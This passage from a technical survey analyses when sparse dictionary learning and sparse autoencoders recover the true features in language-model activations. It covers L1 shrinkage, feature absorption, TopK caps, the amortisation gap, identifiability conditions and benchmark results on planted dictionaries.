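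Mao concludes that a corrected conjecture must exclude algebraic structure that an algorithm can still detect after noise is added, but nobody has found a natural condition that does so. A Gaussian dictionary with independent codes has no obvious structure of this kind, so low-degree bounds are still reasonable evidence of hardness for the planted model with noise, though no general conjecture now supports them.

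## Replacing the true prior with a sparsity penalty

The Bayes-optimal estimator requires the true distribution of the codes, which nobody knows for a language model's activations. In practice, dictionary learning minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the codes, usually L1, or it caps the number of active atoms (L0).

When the dictionary is known, an L1 penalty lowers the maximum density at which recovery works, but an error in one sample's code affects only that sample. Learning the dictionary means fitting the atoms to the codes, so if the codes are biased in the same way in every sample, the atoms become biased too, and more data does not remove the error.

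### A cap on the number of active atoms

Sakata and Kabashima (2012), in *Statistical Mechanics of Dictionary Learning*, applied the replica method to the version with a cap. Their scheme minimises ‖Y − FX‖² over all codes in which a fraction ρ′ of the entries is non-zero. Suppose first that the cap is correct, so ρ′ = ρ. They found that a number of samples proportional to N is enough if α exceeds

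α_c = ρ + √(2/π) v exp(−v²/2),

where v is the level that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds in absolute value with probability ρ. This α_c is also the share of the total sum of squares that comes from the largest ρN of N Gaussian numbers. At ρ = 0.2 it is about 0.65, so a dictionary of 1,000 atoms with 200 active needs 650 dimensions, while the Bayes-optimal estimator needs only slightly more than 200. With 500 dimensions, the capped scheme works up to about 124 active atoms.

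The predicted number of samples per atom is α/(√α − √α_c)². For α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1 this is about 250, compared with a counting bound of 1.25. The number is so large because, even with a wrong dictionary, the atoms that fit best can be chosen separately for each sample. In the calculation, this freedom lets wrong dictionaries fit the data perfectly when α is below α_c.

These numbers are probably too pessimistic. The replica-symmetric solution is unstable here, and Sakata and Kabashima suspect that their sample threshold is only an upper bound. A counting argument also suggests this, because above the counting bound a wrong dictionary has too few free parameters to fit noiseless data exactly. Sakata and Kabashima leave open how many samples the scheme needs when α is between ρ and α_c.

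The cap also has to be close to the true density. A cap that is too low excludes the true codes, while one that is too high allows surplus coefficients, which require more data. For α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, their formulas imply that a cap 20 per cent too high raises the minimum for a stable zero-error solution from 1.25 to about 1.9 samples per atom. With a cap of twice the true density, that solution disappears.

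### A wrong density in the prior

A Bayesian estimator is much less affected by the same mistake, because its prior makes some numbers of active atoms more probable without ruling out the others. In Sakata and Kabashima's Bayesian study, the true density was 0.2, and the zero-error solution remained when the assumed density was 0.16 or 0.3. Only the imperfect solutions got worse.

The free entropy explains why the perfect solution survives. The assumed density changes only the cost of specifying which coefficients are active, which per coefficient is

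−ρ ln ρ′ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ′).

This is 0.500 for the correct density, 0.506 for a density of 0.16 and 0.526 for 0.3. Such small changes do not affect the perfect solution, whose free entropy diverges without noise, but they can affect the other solutions.

### Why the true atoms may not minimise the L1 loss

Two atoms are enough to show how an L1 penalty distorts a dictionary. Let them be perpendicular and of length 1, and let every active coefficient equal 1. The codes cannot be negative, as in a ReLU SAE, but there are no bias terms. Each sample gets the code that minimises

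½‖y − Fx‖² + λ‖x‖₁,

so none of the distortion comes from an encoder.

With the true dictionary, a sample containing one atom gets the coefficient 1 − λ instead of 1, because reducing the coefficient by λ lowers the penalty by λ² and raises the squared-error term by only λ²/2. L1 causes the same shrinkage when the dictionary is known.

Now keep the first atom fixed and tilt the second towards it by a small angle θ.

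- If only the first atom is active, nothing changes.
- If both are active, the tilted dictionary can still reproduce the sample exactly, with coefficients 1/cos θ and 1 − tan θ. They add up to about 2 − θ instead of 2, which saves about λθ in penalty.
- If only the second atom is active, the tilted atom misses a small part of the sample, and the squared error term rises by about θ²/2.

Let p₁₂ be the probability that both atoms are active and p₂ the probability that only the second is. For small λ, the average loss changes by about

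p₂θ²/2 − λp₁₂θ.

Tilting by an angle θ reduces one part of the loss in proportion to θ and increases another in proportion to θ², so a small enough tilt always lowers the total loss if the atoms ever occur together. The best angle is about λp₁₂/p₂.

For independent atoms with ρ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the tilt is only 1.4 degrees. If the second atom occurs with the first as often as it occurs alone, the tilt is about 5 degrees. If it occurs with the first nine times as often as it occurs alone, the small-angle formula no longer applies, and minimising the exact loss numerically gives a tilt between 43 and 44 degrees. The second atom then points almost halfway between the two true directions. It represents the samples containing both atoms by itself, with the first atom's coefficient at zero, an effect interpretability researchers call feature absorption.

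### When the truth is a local minimum

If coefficients have random signs, much of this bias cancels. Suppose there is no noise and λ tends to zero, so that the best dictionary is the one that reproduces the samples exactly with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Let the two atoms a₁ and a₂ have inner product μ, and replace a₁ by a unit vector in the direction a₁ + εa₂. The coefficients x₁ and x₂ become approximately

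(1 + εμ)x₁ and x₂ − εx₁.

When only the first atom is active, the sum of absolute values changes by (εμ + |ε|)|x₁|. When both are active, the second coefficient grows as often as it shrinks, so only εμ|x₁| is left on average. If the second atom is active with probability ρ, the average change over samples containing the first atom is proportional to

εμ + (1 − ρ)|ε|.

This is positive for tilts in both directions exactly when |μ| < 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.2, the atoms can therefore have a cosine similarity of up to 0.8.

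Gribonval and Schnass had found this rule in simulations with two atoms in two dimensions, where the true dictionary was usually the only minimum, apart from copies with the atoms reordered or their signs flipped. Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l₁-minimization Dictionary Learning*, proved the rule as a special case of a condition for all square dictionaries. The true dictionary is a local minimum of the average L1 objective when the inequality in their condition holds, but not when it is strictly reversed.

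Larger dictionaries are harder because an atom's overlaps with many others add up. The theorem of Gribonval and Schnass requires each atom's squared overlaps with all the others to sum to less than (1 − ρ)². This sum is about 1 for a large random square dictionary, so their theorem never applies. The sufficient condition of Wu and Yu counts only roughly the k largest overlaps. For a large random square dictionary, their bounds guarantee a local minimum up to a density of about 0.2 and rule it out above about 0.42.

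If no overlap exceeds μ, their theorem allows k to be of order 1/μ², and they show that this order cannot be improved in general. They conjecture that the same limit holds for overcomplete dictionaries, for which earlier work had proved exact local recovery only for k up to order 1/μ.

*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) analyses the penalised loss that practitioners use, allowing for overcomplete dictionaries, noise and some outliers. It proves that the loss has a local minimum at a distance of order λ from the true dictionary. This minimum reaches the true dictionary only as λ goes to zero. The tilt in the two-atom example is also of order λ.

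| Theorem | Dictionary | Main condition | Samples needed | Local minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gribonval and Schnass | Square | Squared overlaps of each atom add up to less than (1 − ρ)² | Order N log N | At the truth |
| Wu and Yu | Square | k up to order 1/μ² | Order N log N | At the truth |
| Gribonval and colleagues | Overcomplete | The k largest overlaps of each atom add up to at most ¼ | Order MN³ | Within order λ of the truth |

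The condition for overcomplete dictionaries is strict. In a random dictionary of 1,000 atoms in 500 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.21, and the two largest overlaps of some atoms add up to more than ¼. The theorem therefore applies only when each sample has one active atom, and MN³ is 500 billion samples. L1 dictionary learning may well work far outside these conditions, but this theorem doesn't prove that it does. All three results are also only local.

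### What refitting repairs

Shrinkage is easy to undo once the active atoms are known. Choi and colleagues first solve the L1 problem for each sample, then keep the atoms with non-zero coefficients and refit those coefficients without the L1 penalty. Refitting cannot activate new atoms. The dictionary update uses the refitted codes and adds a separate penalty on atoms that are active together and point in similar directions.

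In the two-atom example, refitting alone makes the true dictionary stable. The L1 step selects the right atoms and the refitted coefficients are exactly 1, so there is no residual to move the atoms. If the second atom starts with a small tilt, only the samples in which it occurs alone leave a residual, and this residual moves it back to its true direction.

Refitting does not correct a wrong selection. In the earlier case, the second atom occurs with the first nine times as often as alone. If we start from the absorbed solution, the L1 step selects only the tilted atom for the joint samples. The best single direction for the samples this atom represents is still about 43 degrees from the true one, so the atom stays there.

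### The wrong number of active latents in an SAE

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so they avoid this kind of shrinkage, but researchers must choose the number of active latents (hidden units). They usually treat this as a free choice between sparser codes and better reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that the number has a correct value and that setting it lower makes the SAE learn wrong atoms.

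They prove this for an SAE without bias terms that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. Suppose that atoms i and j are active with sizes mᵢ and mⱼ, but the cap leaves room only for latent i. Tilting latent i towards atom j by a small amount ε recovers part of the missing signal and lowers the squared error by about 2εmᵢmⱼ. In all other samples, the error rises only in proportion to ε². So if some samples have more active atoms than the cap allows, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum.

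In their numerical example, the first atom occurs alone in 40 per cent of samples, both atoms occur together in another 40 per cent, and the rest are empty. With one latent active per sample, the true dictionary has an average loss of 0.4, and a tilted one has 0.154. A dictionary with one latent along the first atom and the other halfway between the two atoms would have zero loss.

The theorem does not fully explain their experiments. It predicts a positive tilt whenever atoms occur together. But in SAEs trained on five features with a cap of 1.8 instead of the correct average of 2, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated features mixed with a negative sign. One likely reason is that these SAEs had bias terms, which can absorb the average contribution of a missing feature, so that only its correlation with the other features matters.

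A larger experiment used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. An average of 11 features were active in each sample, with random correlations between their activations. The SAEs trained on 15 million samples, or 300,000 per feature, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failures.

| Active latents allowed | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes several features |
| 11 | The SAE learns the true features |
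| 18 | Some latents mix features, but many are correct |

With five active latents each, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. Anyone choosing between them by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would wrongly pick the trained SAE.

Starting with too few active latents causes errors that persist after the number is raised. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training with 20 active latents and lowered the number to 11, the SAE still learned the correct features, but when they began with 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, also found that starting with many active latents and gradually reducing them improved training.

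The correct number of active latents is unknown for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure it indirectly, using the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder columns. Mixed latents share components, so their decoder columns tend to be more similar. In the toy model, the similarity was lowest at the true number. For layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2b, the method gives an estimate of about 200 to 250 active latents, close to the number at which simple classifiers built on a few latents worked best. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed use fewer than 100.

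The estimate is rough, because in some layers the similarity hardly changes over a wide range of values. A single number also may not suit all latents. With 750 latents active in layer 12, the cap seemed too high for some and too low for others. They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

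## What a sparse autoencoder's encoder can and cannot compute

An SAE can have the right atoms and the right number of active latents and still compute the wrong codes. AMP and L1 solvers compute each sample's code iteratively, but an SAE's encoder makes a single pass, applying one linear map and then a ReLU or TopK rule.

### Interference in one pass

Suppose the atoms are random unit vectors, every active coefficient equals 1, and the encoder takes the inner product of the sample with each atom. Each inner product is then the true coefficient plus roughly Gaussian interference with variance k/M, as in the first pass of AMP.

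The largest synthetic setting of Choi and colleagues has 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active, and the interference has a standard deviation of 0.28. A threshold of ½ would miss about 2 of the 60 active atoms and select about 450 inactive ones. A TopK rule that keeps the 60 largest values would select about 43 active atoms and 17 inactive ones. L1 minimisation with the same dictionary should find all 60 active atoms.

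A better linear map would hardly help, because of a lower bound given by Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. Scale each latent so that it responds to its own atom with strength 1. The encoder matrix times the dictionary is then an N by N matrix with ones on the diagonal and a rank of at most M. In any such matrix, the mean squared off-diagonal entry is at least

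(N − M)/(M(N − 1)).

For large N this is about (1 − α)/M, compared with 1/M for inner products with random atoms. In the example, the best linear encoder would reduce the variance of the interference by only about 6 per cent.

A threshold of ½ makes no mistakes if even the largest interference among the N atoms stays below ½. The largest of N Gaussian values is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations, so the condition is roughly

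k < M/(8 ln N),

or about 10 active atoms in the example. A theorem of Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, makes this precise. Each coefficient is 1 with probability k/N and otherwise 0. The atoms have length 1 and form a tight frame, which means that they cover all directions evenly. The bias of each latent subtracts the average interference and a further ½, apart from a small correction. The non-zero outputs of the ReLU are then exactly the active atoms, with probability at least 1 − ε, if

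k ≤ M[1/(8 ln(2N/ε)) − μ/6],

where μ is the largest overlap between two atoms. If μ is much smaller than 1/ln N, the encoder can therefore handle k up to order M/log N. For very sparse codes, L1 minimisation has a limit of the same order but with a larger constant.

The guarantee is weak at practical sizes. For 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions and a failure probability of 1 per cent, it holds for at most two active atoms, even if μ is as small as possible for a dictionary of this size. A random dictionary of this size has μ ≈ 0.2, which makes the bound negative.

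An encoder that must work for every set of k atoms, not just typical ones, has a stricter limit on k because the k overlaps can all have the same sign. Each overlap is about 1/√M, so their sum stays below ½ only if k is less than about √M/2. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that the limit has this order for equiangular tight frames, in which every pair of atoms has the same overlap and that overlap is as small as possible. In the example, such a frame would work for any 14 atoms, if one exists at that size. The random-support theorem guarantees less than this, so its constants must be looser than necessary.

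Estimating the coefficients is harder than finding which atoms are active. For every coefficient to be within δ of its true value, the first term in the bracket must be multiplied by δ², so an accuracy of 10 per cent allows roughly a hundredth as many active atoms. Gauss-Bernoulli coefficients can also be arbitrarily close to zero, so no threshold separates them all from the interference.

The geometry of the learned features slightly increases interference. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released decoder matrices, 24 of them from SAEs. Even with the best linear encoder for each matrix, the mean squared interference was 0.6 to 20 per cent above the lower bound, while random dictionaries of the same shapes came within 0.05 per cent of it. SAEs trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of a model stayed within 0.7 per cent of the bound. The excess therefore comes from what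 the network has learned rather than from SAE training.

### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by computing codes in one fixed pass instead of solving for the best code for each sample. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every input. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an ordinary SAE can't meet this condition if N exceeds M and two or more atoms can be active together, even when compressed sensing guarantees that the codes are recoverable.

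The proof compares samples that have one active atom with samples that have two. Let A be the encoder matrix times the true dictionary, so the ReLU's input is Ax.

1. If only atom i is active, latent i must output xᵢ, so Aᵢᵢ = 1.
2. If atoms i and j are both active, latent i must still output xᵢ. It receives xᵢ + Aᵢⱼxⱼ, so Aᵢⱼ = 0.
3. This applies to every pair, so A is the identity matrix, which has rank N. But the sample has only M dimensions, so A has rank at most M, which is a contradiction.

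The argument requires only that an active latent passes its input on unchanged, so it applies to TopK as well as ReLU. Biases do not close the gap. More data or a better optimiser cannot close it either, because it comes from the form of the encoder.

This is consistent with the theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, which concerns only the positions of the active atoms and allows a small probability of failure. The proof of O'Neill and colleagues requires exact values for every possible code. It does not give the size of the gap, but the interference calculation suggests typical errors of about √(k/M) in each coefficient.

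O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions and 3 active atoms per sample. They scored each encoder by the average correlation between its codes and the true codes. First they trained encoders directly on the true codes, so that neither the reconstruction loss nor the learned dictionary could cause the errors. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. The advantage was slightly larger with 500,000 samples, 1,000 atoms in 200 dimensions, and 20 active atoms per sample.

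When the methods had the true dictionary but not the codes, optimising each sample's code separately scored highest. When they had neither, sparse coding, which optimises the codes during training as well as at inference, scored over 10 per cent higher than the SAE on the codes and about 10 per cent higher on the dictionary. Training used about 1,000 samples, or 64 per atom, far more than the counting bound of 1.6. Part of sparse coding's lead may come from signs, because the coefficients were drawn from a normal distribution and the SAE's ReLU cannot output negative values. The encoder with a hidden layer has the same restriction, so signs do not explain its lead over the SAE.

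Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger method might find features the language model does not use. O'Neill and colleagues tested part of this worry on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. They had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict when the feature would be active. The median score was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer, and about 0.6 for both an ordinary SAE and an iterative method that they had not tuned well. The stronger encoder's features were therefore easier to describe, but the test does not show whether GPT-2 uses them.

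### What the loss leaves undetermined

Even a perfect encoder would depend on the dictionary that training produces. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed SAEs that use the same weights for encoding and decoding, have no biases and are trained only to minimise reconstruction error. Their first theorem states that the true dictionary minimises this loss if overlapping atoms form opposite pairs or regular polygons, but the codes can still be wrong.

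In their example of shrinking, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with coefficients 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The opposite atoms mostly cancel, so the sample is (0.5, 0.2) and the encoder computes 0.5, 0.2 and 0. In their example of vanishing, three atoms point 120 degrees apart and have coefficients 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the encoder computes 0.3, 0 and 0.

Both examples have three active atoms in two dimensions, so much of the information is already lost in the data. In the first, the encoder's code reproduces the sample exactly and is sparser than the true code, so no method could detect the error. In the second, a solver could find the sparsest exact code, (0.4, 0.2, 0), but the encoder does not.

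The theorem holds for opposite pairs, where the reconstruction is perfect, but not for the three atoms at 120 degrees. Its proof shows only that the average residual is zero, which is not enough for a minimum. If two of these atoms are active with coefficient 1, each of their latents outputs ½, and the reconstruction has half the correct length. Slightly increasing all the weights reduces this error in proportion to the increase, while the error added to single-atom samples grows only with the square of the increase. So the true dictionary is not a minimum if two of the atoms can be active together.

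Cui and colleagues also show that the true dictionary is optimal, and the codes correct, when the features are extremely sparse, meaning that each feature's probability of being active tends to zero while the number of features stays fixed. Nearly every non-empty sample then contains a single atom, so nothing interferes with it. The result requires that no two atoms have a positive inner product. At most 2M atoms in M dimensions can satisfy this, so the result does not cover dictionaries more than twice overcomplete.

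Outside this limit, they propose changing the loss by multiplying the residual in each dimension by a weight that is smaller where more features overlap. If the decoder is the true dictionary F and e is the error in the codes, the unweighted reconstruction error is ‖Fe‖², but the quantity of interest is ‖e‖². On the language model Pythia-160M, weights based on variance raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. However, no weights can detect a nonzero error e with Fe = 0, and an overcomplete dictionary always allows such errors.

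Even in the limit of extreme sparsity, an SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights can reach zero reconstruction error without learning any of the atoms. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the loss in this limit is a sum of separate errors, one for each atom on its own, so it is zero whenever the SAE reconstructs every atom individually.

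An autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs perfectly without learning the true atoms. Suppose the atoms are the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the encoder weights of two latents are (1, ½) and (½, 1), and the decoder is the inverse of this encoder. Each atom activates both latents and is reconstructed perfectly, but neither decoder column points along a true atom. Allowing only one active latent would rule out this solution, so the failure comes from a loss that does not reward sparsity.

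Tang and colleagues built a benchmark with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, about 10 of them active per sample, and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents. A ReLU SAE had 2,787 latents active on average and recovered none of the features, which suggests that its sparsity penalty was too weak. A TopK SAE with about 54 active latents recovered 84.9 per cent of them. Adding a loss term that pulls some latents towards known features raised this to 87.6 per cent. With a real model, someone would have to supply those features.

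### Where training can stall

Even when the loss has its minimum in the right place, gradient descent may not reach it. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular atoms and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. Latent 1 has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder weights (½, ½), so it is active for both atoms and reconstructs each as their average. Latent 2 is never active, or "dead", so it receives no gradient. As long as the same latents stay active for the same atoms, changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the loss. Tang and colleagues call this a partial minimum.

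The general theorem covers assignments of each atom to one latent. If an encoder can produce an assignment that gives some latent two or more atoms, then that assignment has a partial minimum with positive loss. When there are at least as many latents as atoms, such an assignment also leaves at least one latent dead. Training can stall at these partial minima, but they need not be true local minima, since changing both sets of weights together might reduce the loss.

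The same theorem shows how feature absorption can arise. Suppose a latent for dogs is active for four breeds. If an encoder can produce this pattern, it can also produce one in which a separate latent is active for border collies and the dog latent is active only for the other three breeds. Training can then stall in the second pattern. The theorem does not explain why training would favour absorption, but the L1 penalty gives one reason, because it rewards using a single atom to represent features that occur together.

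Resampling gives dead latents new weights during training. This helps the optimiser minimise the loss but doesn't fix problems with the loss function itself. Tang and colleagues applied resampling after 5,000 steps to an SAE with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3.1 8B, and the final loss was lower than without it.

### A training method with a proof

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a modified training algorithm finds the true atoms. The algorithm adjusts biases by a rule called bias adaptation instead of by gradient descent. The rule gives each latent a target frequency p, lowers its bias if it is active in more than a fraction p of samples, and raises its bias if it is almost never active. A latent moves roughly towards the average of the samples that activate it. If it starts slightly closer to one atom than to the others, that atom is over-represented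 in those samples, so the next step moves the latent closer to that atom.

The theorem assumes Gaussian atoms, noiseless data and exactly k active atoms per sample, with equal positive coefficients in its simplest form. The number k must stay constant as the number of atoms N grows. Leaving out constants, logarithms and small corrections to the exponents, the conditions on the number of latents L and the target frequency are

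L > N p^(−k)

1/N < p < min{N^(−(1+1/k)/2), N^(−2/k), M/N}.

With high probability, every atom then has at least one latent that points almost exactly along it after a fixed number of steps. The lower limit on p is close to each atom's frequency, k/N. If a latent is active much more often than its atom occurs, it is active on too many samples that don't contain the atom. When M is below √N, the upper limit falls to M/N, so p has to match k/N more closely.

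In theory, the SAE needs at least N³ latents, or a billion for 1,000 atoms, because p must be below N^(−2/k), which makes the factor p^(−k) at least N². In practice, far fewer are enough. A version with several groups of latents, each with its own target frequency, recovered all 128 atoms in 42 dimensions with 8,192 latents, even though half of the samples had 20 active atoms. With badly chosen frequencies, it recovered only 3.9 per cent of the atoms.

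The proof shows that, under these assumptions, neither the data nor the one-pass encoder prevents an SAE from learning the atoms, and that controlling the biases removes an obstacle in the optimiser. It does not guarantee accurate codes, because the amortisation gap remains. On real activations, the improvement was small. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents from different random starts. With their method, 0.37 per cent of latents had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 0.32 per cent with TopK.

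### When two runs must agree

Two SAEs with the same dictionary can still activate different atoms for the same input. Suppose a dictionary has four atoms in a plane: two perpendicular ones, a and b, and the two diagonals between them, (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. If negative coefficients are allowed, any sample in the plane can be coded exactly with either a and b or the two diagonals, so one SAE could use the first pair and another SAE the second. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves more generally that, for some dictionaries, every continuous sparse encoder has an alternative with the same reconstruction accuracy but different active atoms.

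Compressed sensing excludes such dictionaries with the restricted isometry property, which requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Fz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse vector z. The difference between two sparse codes is also sparse, so two clearly different codes cannot give the same sample. Checking every possible set of atoms is infeasible. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* therefore uses an approximate version, which applies only to sets formed by combining the active atoms of two samples from the data.

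The paper proves that if two SAEs satisfy this condition, have small reconstruction errors, and have codes that are varied enough, then their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same up to order and sign. The variety requires that each atom is sometimes the only one two samples share, so no two atoms can always occur together, and that the coefficients vary continuously. The remaining differences vanish as the reconstruction errors go to zero.

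The conditions concern the data and the learned dictionary, but a small reconstruction error also requires a good enough encoder. The paper replaces the single pass with five steps of the form

z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(y − b)),

where AbsTopK keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and S is a learned matrix that can subtract the interference from atoms already found. On synthetic data with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, this nearly solved the problem. The overlap between the active atoms of two runs (the number active in both, divided by the number active in either) rose from 0.487 to 0.997. The similarity of their dictionaries rose from 0.933 to 0.999, so the one-pass encoder had been holding back the dictionary too.

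On activations from Pythia-160M, the same change reduced the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148 but made the runs less alike. The overlap of active atoms fell from 0.526 to 0.375, and the similarity of the dictionaries fell from 0.858 to 0.797. The paper attributes this to the optimiser, because the more flexible encoder achieved the lowest error of all the models tested. The data may also be responsible. An error of 0.148, on activations scaled to length 1, is far larger than the theorem allows. If the activations have no exact sparse code, many different codes can fit them about equally well, and a more flexible encoder can compute more of these codes.

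## Recovery experiments with known dictionaries

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested SAEs on planted data in a 2022 interim report, *Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*. They scored each true atom by its cosine similarity to the nearest learned atom, a measure researchers still use. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) notes that such tests have typically had only about twice as many atoms as dimensions, whereas SAEs for real networks often have 32 to 256 times as many. Results for larger dictionaries range from near-perfect recovery to scores barely above chance.

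### Scoring a learned dictionary

The nearest-atom score lets one learned atom count as the match for several true ones. A learned atom halfway between two perpendicular true atoms, for example, scores 0.71 for both. Choi and colleagues instead pair the atoms one to one, using an algorithm called Hungarian matching to find the pairing π with the highest total similarity. Their dictionary score is the average over the pairs,

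(1/N) Σᵢ cos(fᵢ, f̂_π(i)),

where fᵢ is a true atom and f̂_π(i) is the learned atom paired with it. For atoms of length 1, the squared error of Sakata and Kabashima is 2 minus twice this score, so a score of 0.98 means an error of 0.04.

The code score is the average correlation between matched coefficients. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so an SAE's score stays the same if it shrinks all of an atom's coefficients by the same factor.

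Even an unrelated dictionary has a dictionary score above zero, because the matching picks the best of many random pairs. The largest cosine similarity between a fixed direction and N random ones in M dimensions is roughly √(2 ln N/M), or slightly less at practical sizes. This chance level is about 0.14 for 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions and about 0.35 for 3,200 atoms in 100 dimensions, so a score of 0.35 can mean partial learning in one experiment and none in another. The code score of an unrelated dictionary is close to zero at any size.

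Some researchers report the share of true atoms whose similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8 or 0.95. This share distinguishes a dictionary in which half the atoms are perfect and the rest are random from one in which every atom is mediocre, even though both could have an average similarity of 0.57.

### Recovery collapses as the dictionary grows

Choi and colleagues ran the largest systematic test, using noiseless samples with 768 dimensions and about 60 active atoms each. The atoms were random and active independently. The coefficients were positive and mostly between 0.6 and 1.6, so few were small enough to be hard to detect. They trained each method on a million samples for five passes, from three random starts, with exactly as many latents as true atoms. For TopK, they tried caps of 60, 90 and 120 active latents and reported the best result.

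The table gives dictionary scores when all atoms are equally likely to be active. MP-SAE is an SAE variant that chooses atoms one at a time, each time taking the one that best matches the part of the input not yet explained. The last column shows scores for Choi and colleagues' own method.

| Atoms | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | MP-SAE | Per-sample sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
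| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.810 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.227 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.181 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The declines are abrupt. MP-SAE goes from almost perfect recovery to chance between 6,144 and 9,216 atoms, and TopK loses most of its score over the same interval. At 12,288 atoms, the TopK SAE still explains 40 per cent of the variance with a dictionary only slightly better than random.

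The sharp drop must come mainly from a failure to learn the atoms, because the limits of a one-pass encoder would cause only a modest loss. An encoder that already had the true atoms would face the same interference at every dictionary size, since interference depends only on the number of active atoms and the number of dimensions. With a TopK rule, it would pick about 49 of the 60 active atoms from a dictionary of 3,072 and about 43 from a dictionary of 12,288.

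### Separating the encoder from the dictionary

Choi and colleagues also tested how much of the error came from the encoder at each dictionary size. The table compares the code scores from each SAE's encoder with those from running an L1 solver for 50 steps on the same dictionary.

| Atoms | ReLU, own encoder | ReLU, solver | TopK, own encoder | TopK, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.833 | 0.975 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
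| 6,144 | 0.780 | 0.962 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| 9,216 | 0.555 | 0.672 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 12,288 | 0.157 | 0.168 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The solver recovers most of what the encoder missed when the dictionary is good, but it can do almost nothing with a bad dictionary because that dictionary has no true atoms to select.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, reached the same conclusion with a different test. They trained SAEs on data in which some pairs of atoms never occurred together, then tested them on those pairs. For example, the training data might combine atom 1 with atom 2, and atom 2 with atom 3, while only the test data combined atoms 1 and 3. The SAEs failed this test. A solver that used the SAE's dictionary still fell short, but the same solver with the true dictionary recovered the codes almost perfectly at every size tested. They describe the SAE's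 atoms as pointing in "substantially wrong directions".

A bad encoder can still cause a bad dictionary, since the decoder learns from the encoder's codes. Replacing the encoder after training would then be too late to fix the dictionary. This fits the success of Choi and colleagues, who solve for the codes before every dictionary update.

Solving for the codes during training is not enough. MP-SAE also computes its codes iteratively, but it collapsed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues alternated between an L1 solver and dictionary updates. This gave better dictionaries than SAEs when there were few atoms, but both methods failed when there were many. Choi and colleagues could not get stable results from the alternating method in their own settings.

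Their own method adds refitting and a similarity penalty. They tested each on activations from the language model Pythia-160M, using 12,288 atoms. With the L1 solver alone, 9,767 atoms were never active. Refitting brought all of them into use but left about 3,200 near-duplicates, which the similarity penalty removed. Shrinkage may therefore be one reason the plain method breaks down at scale, although this test had no known dictionary. The full method takes roughly ten times as long to train as a ReLU SAE.

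### More samples than the thresholds require

The counting bound for these experiments is N/(1 − 60/768) samples, or about 1.085 per atom. Message passing should start to learn at 1/α samples per atom, or N²/M samples in total.

| Atoms | Counting bound | N²/M | A million samples, relative to the counting bound | Relative to N²/M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 3,332 | 12,288 | 300 times | 81 times |
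| 6,144 | 6,665 | 49,152 | 150 times | 20 times |
| 9,216 | 9,997 | 110,592 | 100 times | 9 times |
| 12,288 | 13,329 | 196,608 | 75 times | 5 times |

The SAEs therefore failed despite having more than enough samples. However, N²/M is only approximate, and its derivation assumes that coefficients average to zero, while the coefficients here are all positive. The sign difference is probably a minor problem, because subtracting the average sample from the data leaves coefficients that average to zero, and the same linear calculation then gives N²/M again. The counting bound does not depend on the signs of the coefficients.

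Per-sample sparse coding succeeded with the same number of samples and passes. This is better evidence that a million samples are enough, because it doesn't depend on either formula.

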